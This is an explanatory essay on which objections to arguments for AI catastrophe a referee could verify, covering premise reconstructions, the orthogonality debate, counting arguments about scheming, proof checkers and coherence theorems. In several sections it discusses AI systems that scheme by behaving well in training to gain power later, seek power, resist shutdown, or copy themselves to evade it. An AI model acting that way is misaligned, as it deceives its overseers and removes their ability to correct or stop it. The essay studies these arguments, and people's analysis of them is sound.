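# Which objections to AI-risk arguments can be checked, and which turn on disputed premises

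## What makes an objection checkable, and why does payment depend on it?

Arguments for catastrophic AI risk hold that advanced artificial intelligence could kill most people or permanently take control of the future from humans. An outsider can settle some objections to these arguments, such as that a calculation is wrong or that a cited study did not find what the argument says it found. Other objections dispute what will happen, what causes what, or what would be bad, and two well-informed people can disagree about these for years without either making a mistake that a referee could identify. This difference matters for payment because anyone who offers money for a refutation has to be able to tell when they have received one, and a critic who might spend a month writing it needs to be able to tell too.

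The most common argument for AI risk goes roughly like this. Companies or governments build AI systems that plan and act in the world far better than people do. These systems pursue goals, but nobody knows how to make sure they are the goals the builders intended, so some systems end up with goals that differ from ours. Power is useful for nearly any goal, so these systems have a reason to acquire it and to resist anyone who tries to switch them off. By then they are too capable for people to correct. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "core argument" of this kind, which he thinks lies behind much of the concern about misaligned AI.

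### Premises and the steps between them

A premise is a claim that an argument starts from and does not itself prove. To see what the premises are, somebody usually has to write a reconstruction, that is, rewrite the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives one for Carlsmith's argument, with a label for each claim. By 2070:

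1. Possibility: building powerful AI systems that act as agents will be feasible and affordable.
2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Power-Seeking: some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
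6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Reconstructions of the argument differ, and refuting one does not necessarily refute the others, so a referee has to know which one an objection targets. Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, while Thorstad states the claims unconditionally. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises Leonard Dung's version, which uses the year 2100.

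An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, it is valid to argue that all city buses stop running at midnight, that the number 12 is a city bus, and that the number 12 therefore stops running at midnight. If the number 12 actually ran all night, the first premise would be false and the argument would still be valid. It would be unsound, though, because a sound argument is valid and has only true premises.

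A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* points out. In one of its examples, the premises are that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. The premises and conclusion were all true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid because the same reasoning would also lead to the conclusion that a gardener living there was a pope.

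An unstated premise is a claim that an argument needs but does not state. For example, "Power would help this system reach its goal, so it will seek power" needs the premise that the system does whatever helps with that goal, regardless of what else it values. Thorstad disputes this premise. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that wants some power may also want far less than all of it. Thorstad therefore holds that the argument needs a much stronger claim than the usual one, namely that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

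Without that step, the argument supports its conclusion much less, or not at all. Carlsmith notes that his main arguments do not need the systems to arrive within any particular period, so removing the date of 2070 would not weaken them in this way.

Not every argument is meant to be valid. Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness*, a textbook chapter, notes that there is an agreed standard for deductive arguments, which are supposed to guarantee their conclusions, but none for inductive ones, which only make them likely. Much of the case for AI risk is inductive. For example, some trained agents have learned the wrong goal in experiments, so more capable ones probably will too. A critic can correctly reply that this does not follow with certainty, but the argument was only meant to show that it is probable.

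### What the parties can see and what an outsider can verify

Economists have studied for decades how to pay for things that are hard to judge. In the 1980s, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that real contracts leave a great deal out. The theory distinguishes what is observable, which both parties to a deal can see, from what is verifiable, which an outsider such as a judge can also establish.

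Paying for performance requires terms that are detailed enough in advance and a result that someone can verify later. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that needs pure coal from the mine next door. Coal has many possible impurities, and the parties cannot say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. The mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal, although both sides can see what the contract left out. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize that Hart shared with Bengt Holmström, has an example closer to the present subject, in which a company hires a researcher to develop a new technology. Nobody may be able to specify the invention beforehand, and afterwards a court may be unable to establish how good it is or what it did for profits.

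Societies face the same difficulty when they reward inventors. According to lecture notes from the University of Oslo, which follow the economist Jean Tirole, a prize proportional to an invention's social value would in principle work better than a patent. But that value is hard to estimate even in hindsight, and it would be hard to set up a reliable institution to pay the prize.

Suppose a funder promises $10,000 to anyone who refutes a particular argument for AI catastrophe. A critic submits an objection, and the funder replies that it does not succeed. If the objection was that the author multiplied some numbers wrongly, anyone with a calculator can check it. If it was that advanced systems will not care about power, no third party can settle the dispute. The funder can then reject a good objection honestly, because someone who finds the case for AI risk convincing will tend to find objections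 to it weak. A sceptical judge would tend to err the other way. Even if the funder privately sees that the critic is right, the critic cannot compel payment. Reputation gives a funder who wants more entries some reason to pay, but onlookers can punish a broken promise only if they can tell that the funder broke it.

A critic who foresees all this will not do the work. Similarly, the owner of Hart's power plant may build it somewhere less convenient for fear of what the mine's owner will later demand. So a promise to pay is dependable only to the extent that it is based on what an outsider can verify.

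In theory, a contract can get round this problem by inducing the parties to reveal what they both know, as Eric Maskin and Tirole pointed out. In Hart's version, the mine's manager announces her cost of supplying coal, say $100 a ton. The plant knows the true cost and may challenge her by claiming that it is $80. If it does, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and gets the chance to sell at the midpoint, $90. If she sells, she shows that she lied, because she would lose money at a true cost of $100, and the plant receives the fine. If she declines, the plant pays a fine of the same size. She therefore does best to tell the truth from the start. Hart knows of nobody who has used such a scheme, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says the debate over the theory's foundations is not yet settled.

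Maskin and Tirole's scheme gets two parties to reveal a fact they both already know. In a dispute over AI risk, neither the funder nor the critic knows whether AI systems in 2050 will seek power over people. That fact is therefore not even observable in the economists' sense, and no contract can reveal it.

In incomplete-contract theory, when nobody can verify a result, the question becomes who has the right to decide. For a contest, the natural answer is a panel. A judged prize pays the entries that a panel finds best or most persuasive, and entrants know, or should know, that their task is to persuade that panel. An error bounty is a standing offer to pay for each error that someone demonstrates, like the bounties software companies offer for security flaws. It therefore needs objections that can be checked.

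### The definition and the kinds of objection

An objection is checkable if competent third parties would reach the same verdict on it by an agreed procedure, whatever they think of AI risk. The procedure corresponds to the contract's terms, and the third parties to the court. The verdict must not depend on their views of AI risk because most people competent to judge these arguments already have a view of them. A checkable objection can be wrong, as long as believers and sceptics would reach the same verdict on it.

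*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar standard to errors in scientific papers. It looked only for "objective" errors, those with a clear right or wrong answer, such as wrong calculations, invalid derivations and claims that do not match the reported results. It left out novelty, significance and clarity. Its checker, built on the language model GPT-5, went through 2,500 published AI papers. The researchers then examined 316 of the alleged errors by hand and confirmed 263, including a paper that gave a dataset 30 million entries when it has about 0.3 million. The other 53, about one in six, were false alarms, so anyone who paid for such allegations without checking them would pay for some that are wrong.

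*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) applies a related test to referees' remarks, counting them as objective only if one can verify them from the paper. This test was awkward to apply in the study when a paper had been revised. If a referee writes that an experiment is missing and the authors then add it, the referee appears to be mistaken in light of the latest version. An agreed procedure for checking objections therefore has to specify which version of the text to use.

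Nine kinds of objection follow, from the easiest to verify to the hardest. Most of the examples are hypothetical.

| Kind of objection | Example of what the critic disputes | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum | An author multiplies 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 and gets 0.4 | Redoing the sum (the answer is 0.2) |
| Code that differs from its description | The paper gives one growth rate and the program uses another | Comparing the two and running the program |
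| Misread source | An author cites a study of game-playing agents as a finding about chatbots | Reading the cited passage; harder if the citation is vague |
| Invalid step | "Power is useful to many agents, so many agents will seek total power" | Finding a possible case where the premises are true and the conclusion false, once both sides accept a reconstruction |
| Shift in a word's meaning | "Misaligned" means slightly off in one premise and ruthless in the next | Fixing one meaning throughout and testing the argument again, if the author's meaning is clear enough |
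| Causal premise | Training on human feedback produces systems that seek power | Experiments, for systems that exist; no procedure for systems that do not |
| Forecast premise | Powerful AI agents will be affordable by 2070 | Waiting; no procedure before then |
| Conceptual premise | People who live well but decide nothing count as disempowered | No general procedure; now and then a contradiction or counterexample that both sides accept |
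| Value judgement | A future without humanity would be a catastrophe | No procedure |

The fourth and fifth rows are less secure than the first three because they depend on what the author meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the sentence "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries", which supports different inferences depending on who is visiting whom. Logicians will agree on what follows from each reading but may disagree about which one the speaker intended. The word "misaligned" is ambiguous too. Thorstad observes that, on common definitions, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It would be no surprise if companies deployed systems that were misaligned in that sense, and nothing alarming would follow. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* belongs to the same type of dispute, over the word "intelligence".

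Causal premises are partly checkable and partly disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, and an objection based on a different result would be checkable. Repeating it would not settle what the result implies about far more capable systems. The report concluded in February 2026 that the evidence was not yet enough to reliably determine whether and how present capabilities and tendencies would scale up to a loss of human control.

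Forecasts are uncertain, but they rank above conceptual premises because a forecast with a date and clear terms can eventually be checked, even if a payment in 2070 is not much use to a critic today. No event will decide what "disempowered" ought to mean. Disagreements about values are at least as hard to settle. Thorstad mentions philosophers who would deny that a future without humanity is a catastrophe, for example because our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are, and no measurement bears on whether those philosophers are right.

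All six premises in Thorstad's list fall in the last four rows. Possibility and Incentives are forecasts. Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking are largely causal claims about systems nobody has built yet. Disempowerment is a forecast that depends on a contested concept, and Catastrophe is a value judgement. The checkable objections concern the steps that connect the premises, and the calculations, programs and citations that authors offer in support of them.

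### Checkable does not mean important

Most of the errors that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed were minor. The checker and the human reviewers each marked the errors that might be substantive, for instance because they could change a paper's results or mislead a reader. The checker marked 76 and the humans 86, with 62 in common. They therefore disagreed on 38 of the 100 errors that at least one side marked, even though the humans had confirmed that all 100 were errors. Whether a conclusion depends on a particular step is likewise easier to settle in a short deductive argument, where one can delete the step and see if the conclusion still follows, than in a long inductive one.

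Paying only for what is checkable also changes what people look for. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for jobs with several tasks. In the Academy's paper, the example is a schoolteacher whose salary depends on test results and who therefore puts less effort into encouraging curiosity and independent thought, which are harder to measure. The same paper cites a field experiment in Chinese factories in which a piece-rate bonus raised output and lowered quality. A bounty that paid the same sum for every error could similarly attract many reports of misprints.

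A claim that can't be verified may still be true. For example, a referee cannot check today whether some advanced AI systems will seek power over people or none will, but one of those claims is true. A critic who disputes such a premise may therefore be right even if they can't collect a bounty for it, and the person defending the premise may be right too.

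## Can an argument for AI catastrophe be shown to be invalid?

A critic can show that an argument for AI catastrophe is invalid by describing a possible case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. The critic doesn't need to take a view on whether the catastrophe will happen, so this seems to be an objection that a referee could check.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise it against what they call the standard argument. They put the argument together from the writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, and give it two premises:

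1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity. Premise 2 is a short form of Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible.

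### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if one reads them charitably, but that the charitable readings differ. In premise 1, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the human kind and more of it. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a goal that somebody else has set. Premises that use a word in two senses do not connect. (Every bank has a vault and the river has a bank, but the river has no vault.)

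The obvious remedy is to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout, and they try both. If the word means general intelligence, premise 2 looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, and someone who had grown up counting sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. If the word means instrumental intelligence, Go programs already play better than any person, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the game and realise things such as that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that could realise all this would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

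Müller and Cannon consider four replies in defence of premise 2: very intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect but never revise their goals, or might revise their goals but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A single possible agent that thinks hard about its paperclips and carries on making them is enough to show that great intelligence and that goal can go together. The fact that some people change their goals shows that reflection can change goals, but not that it must, and a logician can verify this without any opinion about AI. Reflection might still lead every sufficiently intelligent agent away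 from paperclips, but that needs its own argument, and Müller and Cannon mostly leave the burden of proof with the other side.

When the two philosophers discussed the paper online, a reader offered AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that never changes its goal and would be superintelligent if anyone had enough computing power to run it. But the two philosophers do not count AIXI as generally intelligent, because it cannot revise its goal, and they had already set it aside in the paper for that reason. A counterexample can settle whether an argument is valid only if both sides agree that it is an example of the thing in question.

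### Judging a new goal by the old one

Within months, the mathematician Olle Häggström responded in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He considers the four replies in turn. He rejects the idea that a superintelligent system could not reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any thinking we can. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goals but not act on them, because an AI system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open whether it would reflect on its final goals, since this may depend on its design. The remaining question is whether reflection would change those goals.

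A system whose final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips might be prompted to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping its present goal would nearly always lead to more.

There are exceptions to the claim that an AI will keep its original goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful system threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser then rewrites its goal because this will lead to more paperclips.

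He argues similarly that the Go program could consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". Whether it would accept the sentence depends on what "negative utility" means, and for a system that values only winning at Go, the phrase means fewer wins. The sentence is then false, and a more intelligent system is less likely to believe it, just as it is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

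The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a system whose final goal was making paperclips could not see that ecosystems are more worthwhile, and switch. Häggström answered that a system which did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later conceded that this answer "has a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. They might not be if there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but does not claim to refute it, and accepts that if it holds, most of his reasoning about paperclips fails. Even then people might not be safe, because it might be morally right to replace us with something that experiences more pleasure.

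Both sides agree on the logic, which requires "intelligence" to have a single meaning throughout the argument. They disagree about whether the widest kind of intelligence brings moral motivation with it. The objection began with the meaning of a word, but it now depends on a question in metaethics that referees have no procedure for settling.

### From possible to likely

Häggström says that the conclusion survives his doubts because a "risk" is any probability above zero, and uncertainty about the moral question does not reduce the probability to zero. This definition makes the conclusion easy to reach but weak. He adds that he does not mean a tiny probability, and puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. But that estimate rests on other considerations, because the two premises are just as consistent with a risk of one in a billion.

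The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what could exist. People who cite it sometimes seem to mean that a harmful goal is fairly likely, or even that you can learn nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence. The name may add to the confusion, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The step from "possible" to "likely" is invalid. For example, a locksmith's machine can cut a key of almost any shape, but a copy of your front-door key will usually open your front door.

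Any argument that relies on the orthogonality thesis alone has this gap, but many versions don't rely on it alone. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines an argument whose first premise is that any given superhuman system is "likely" to be goal-directed, and lists reasons to believe this, such as the economic value of goal-directed behaviour. Grace's criticism is that "goal-directed" may change meaning during the argument. A company might pay for a system that reliably books flights, and a system can be goal-directed in that sense without trying to control everything that might affect its bookings.

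### Counting the ways to go wrong

One way to argue that a possible outcome is likely is to count the ways it could happen. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses the worry that a system might behave well in training only to gain power later, which he calls scheming. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would serve nearly all of them, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

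Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack this argument with a parody. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right and fails on new ones. There are many more ways to overfit than to generalise, because an overfitting network can do anything on the new examples. By the same reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

Belrose and Pope illustrate the numbers with an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. The network trained on only 992 problems. Among the assignments that get those 992 right, the share that also get more than half of the others right was too small for Belrose and Pope to compute with standard software. The network still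 generalised to problems it had not seen. Training can also produce networks that generalise badly, so the result can't be explained by such networks being unreachable. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and no better than chance on others, and these were often close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

The parody uses the same method as the example of the gardener at the Vatican. One such case is decisive against a deductive argument, but the counting argument is inductive, and good inductive reasoning sometimes leads to false conclusions. Carlsmith made this point in reply with a story about Bob, who eats out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, Chinese is a sensible guess. You then learn that he played golf last week,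 although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Guessing that he went to the cinema would have been wrong but reasonable, and you still have little reason to think he dislikes Chinese food.

That is a fair point about a single failed prediction, but networks generalise again and again, so this way of counting has a poor record of predicting what training produces. Carlsmith allows that this record might be evidence of a bias in training that also works against schemers. Someone would then have to identify the bias. If it favours simple networks, for example, it might help schemers, since a schemer's goal can be arbitrarily simple.

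The safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the parody counts behaviours when it should count settings of a network's internal numbers, because training selects settings and many different settings produce the same behaviour. For example, if a network has 1,000 bits of memory and memorising the training examples takes up 600 of them, the other 400 can take any value, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ networks that memorise. If a general rule takes up only 100 bits, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ networks that follow the rule. Networks that generalise then outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, and the parody's false conclusion no longer follows. One of the essay's authors answered that counting behaviours was the natural reading of the original argument, and that counting settings or programs gives a weaker case for scheming.

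The discussion below the essay also distinguished overfitting from scheming. An overfitting network fails on new test problems, so its developers notice. A capable schemer would pass those tests, since passing them is part of its plan. We therefore cannot infer from networks' success on new problems how many of them would scheme if they were capable of it. On the other side, one participant recalled the game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix the problem, although countless strange rules would have fitted those episodes equally well.

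All this rests on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The answer it gives depends on how one lists the possibilities, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and a straight line is drawn at random across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means, which is undefined until someone specifies how the line is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if the line's two ends are chosen at random on the circle, 1/2 if a random point is chosen along a radius and the line is drawn through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle.

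A commenter there replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals on almost any way of listing them. The author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have arisen by chance. In each case the outcome depends on the selection process, which a count of the possibilities does not describe.

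Belrose and Pope show, then, that "most of the possibilities are bad" does not by itself make a bad result likely. Their parody cannot settle the causal premise that training favours schemers. Their own conclusion has a similar gap. They argue that the main arguments for scheming fail and infer that its probability is perhaps 0.1% or less, but the failure of those arguments would not by itself make scheming improbable. They also need evidence that training works against schemers, and they give only a brief list of reasons and promise more later.

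### Any invalid argument can be repaired

Suppose an argument goes from premises P1 and P2 to a conclusion C, and is invalid. Now add a third premise:

P3: If P1 and P2, then C.

In any case where P1, P2 and P3 are all true, C must be true as well. There is no longer a possible case with true premises and a false conclusion, so the new argument is valid. This works whatever the sentences are about, even for "snow is white, grass is green, so the moon is made of cheese".

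P3 is also the weakest premise that makes the argument valid. Suppose adding some other premise, Q, would make it valid. Then if Q is true, P1 and P2 cannot both be true while C is false. P3 rules out only that case, at least as logicians use "if", so anyone who adds Q is committed to P3.

The repair makes the critic's task harder. A possible case was enough to show that the original argument was invalid. To show that P3 is false, in the logician's sense, the critic has to establish that P1 and P2 are actually true and C is actually false. Müller and Cannon cannot do this, because they do not claim that C is false. They can say at most that nobody has given a good reason to believe P3.

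In the online discussion, the two philosophers offered a more formal version of the argument. Its first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. Its second premise is that there is such a prospect, and it concludes that there is an existential risk. This version is valid, so the philosophers were no longer charging the argument with invalidity but disputing a premise. They doubted the second premise because perhaps no one system could have both features.

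It makes sense for a referee to repair an argument by adding an unstated premise when the author clearly believes that premise and would defend it. Ordinary arguments leave premises unstated, so a referee who allowed no repairs would reject most of them, but if every repair were allowed, no argument would ever be found invalid. The two-premise argument, for example, never states that some of the goals a superintelligent system might have would lead it to kill everyone. Bostrom plainly thinks this, so a referee can add it.

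Other repairs change the argument. Müller and Cannon consider adding the premise that no goal is better than any other, so that there is nothing for a superintelligent system to discover by reflecting. This would protect the orthogonality thesis, but it relies on a philosophical position that people who warn about AI have not defended. Häggström, who is sceptical of moral realism but still argues about ethics nearly every day, calls it "a pretty bad straw man". Müller and Cannon also consider adding that a superintelligent system might know what is right and not be moved by it. The argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis, so it would be a new argument with a new premise to defend.

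Repairing an invalid argument can also change its conclusion. If "poses an existential risk" now means only that the probability of existential catastrophe is not zero, the argument may be valid, but it no longer supports the conclusion most readers thought it had.

### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. These programs can now check proofs far too long for a human referee to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of that conjecture about prime numbers, which had been open since 1859. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language made for this purpose.

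Philosophers have used such tools too. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave a computer the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, which had circulated in manuscript since the early 1970s. In 2013 an automated prover called LEO-II found that the argument's axioms contradict one another, which nobody had noticed. Their 2016 paper, *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, describes the discovery.

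The fault lies in Gödel's definition of an essence. Roughly, he counts a property as an essence of a thing if having that property guarantees having all the thing's other properties. He leaves out the condition that the thing must have the property itself. Nothing could have the property of not being identical to itself, so that property trivially guarantees every other property and counts as an essence of every object. Gödel also says that a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must have an instance. Nothing can then exist necessarily, because every object has an essence that can't have an instance. But his axioms imply that something could exist necessarily, which contradicts this. The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument includes the missing condition, and a program confirmed that its axioms are consistent.

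Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so Gödel's version is technically valid. It cannot be sound, because its premises cannot all be true. Believers and atheists can both verify this, which makes it a good example of a checkable objection to a philosophical argument. The objection doesn't settle whether God exists or whether Scott's axioms are true.

The same tools could check an argument about AI once somebody had translated it into symbols. For Müller and Cannon's two premises, the translator has to decide whether "intelligent" becomes one symbol or two. The checker will accept the argument if the translator uses one symbol and adds a premise linking uncontrolled systems with dangerous goals to existential risk, but it will reject the step if the translator uses two. Both results will be correct, and the dispute is about which translation to use. Mathematicians have much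 less trouble of this kind with the Riemann hypothesis, because they agree on what it means and can compare the formal version with it. People who argue about AI risk have no such agreement about "superintelligent" or "out of human control".

Sometimes there is no agreed statement of the argument to check. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to critics who say their work will destroy the world, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They also say that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the case for AI catastrophe, do not set out their premises clearly. If they are right, a critic has to reconstruct the argument, and the proponent can always reply that the reconstruction is not the argument they made.

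### A sceptical argument under the same test

Sceptics' arguments have gaps of the same kinds. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrite three of them as numbered premises. One, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, draws on remarks by the psychologist Steven Pinker and others. In brief:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several checkpoints.
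2. These include the decision to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the ability to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, humans have an opportunity to intervene to prevent or mitigate the risk.

The conclusion is that humans can prevent existential threats from superintelligent AI by making appropriate decisions at these points.

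This argument is invalid as written. Under premise 3, there will be an opportunity to "prevent or mitigate" the catastrophe, but the conclusion is only about preventing it. If people could make the catastrophe less likely at every checkpoint but never rule it out, all three premises would be true and the conclusion false. Readers can check this from the wording alone, although a defender could fairly ask to delete "or mitigate" and have the revised argument assessed.

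Deleting those words makes premise 3 a much stronger claim and exposes the assumptions the argument relied on. Swoboda and colleagues identify two behind the most promising checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system. The first is that people would recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and the second is that they would cooperate to stop anyone from doing so. Both are forecasts, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt them, partly because new abilities in AI models have been hard to predict and partly because no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. They argue that a superintelligent system could get round the later checkpoints, for example by copying itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. But that reply depends on how capable such a system would be, which believers and sceptics dispute.

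Another of the three, the Distraction Argument, is valid as first stated. Its first premise is that talking about existential risk has four effects, including more hype and investment in AI. Its second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today, and the conclusion is that it does distract. The argument is valid because the second premise, like P3, is a conditional that links the first premise to the conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues therefore focus on the premises. They find little evidence that talk of existential risk causes the listed effects, and point out that people can pay attention to one problem without neglecting another.

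## Do the cited theorems and studies say what the argument needs?

Arguments for AI risk often take a step from somewhere else, such as a theorem, a survey or a reported incident. An outsider can then open the source and compare it with the sentence that cites it. The most discussed example concerns a group of results in decision theory that writers on AI safety call "coherence theorems" and use to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. Their argument has two premises:

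1. According to certain theorems, an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.

The conclusion is that such systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Expected utility is a weighted average. If a bet on a fair coin wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, its expected value in money is 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3. Expected utility works the same way, except that the numbers measure how much the agent wants each outcome and the probabilities are the agent's own. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, paying a dollar to end up with what you already had is dominated by keeping the dollar.

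Many of these writers then infer that an expected-utility maximiser will probably pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared the theorems to a dozen spotlights that all point at the same structure. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviews the results cited for the first premise and concludes that none of them supports it.

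### What the theorems establish

The best known is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It deals with preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
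2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when Z is likely enough.

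Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorem, so it gives no reason to think that an agent that breaks one of the axioms will lose anything. Thornley also finds a gap in each of the other results.

| Result | What it establishes | What premise 1 would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | The four axioms are equivalent to acting as if one maximises expected utility | A reason why breaking an axiom leads to dominated strategies |
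| Savage's theorem | A similar equivalence, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same |
| Dutch book argument | Someone can sell an agent a set of bets that guarantees a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Some constraint on preferences as well as beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that leaves no circumstance at zero | A reason to think the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

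The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs, because it is about domination. But it assumes complete preferences, so it can't prove that advanced agents must have them. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

### The egg and the wedding album

An agent that always chooses when it has to can still have incomplete preferences, because there are two ways to have no preference between two things. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But you may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one violates the completeness axiom.

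Showing that this agent will lose out requires a money pump, a series of trades that the agent is willing to make and that leaves it worse off. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A.

1. It can keep A or swap it for B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may swap.
2. If it has swapped, it can keep B or swap it for A-minus. It doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so it may swap again.

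After both swaps, the agent has its egg back and is a dollar poorer. It has pursued a dominated strategy, even if it knew about both offers from the start.

But the agent's preferences allow these swaps without requiring them. Thornley suggests it could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It turned down A at the first step and likes A-minus less than A, so at the second step it keeps B. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

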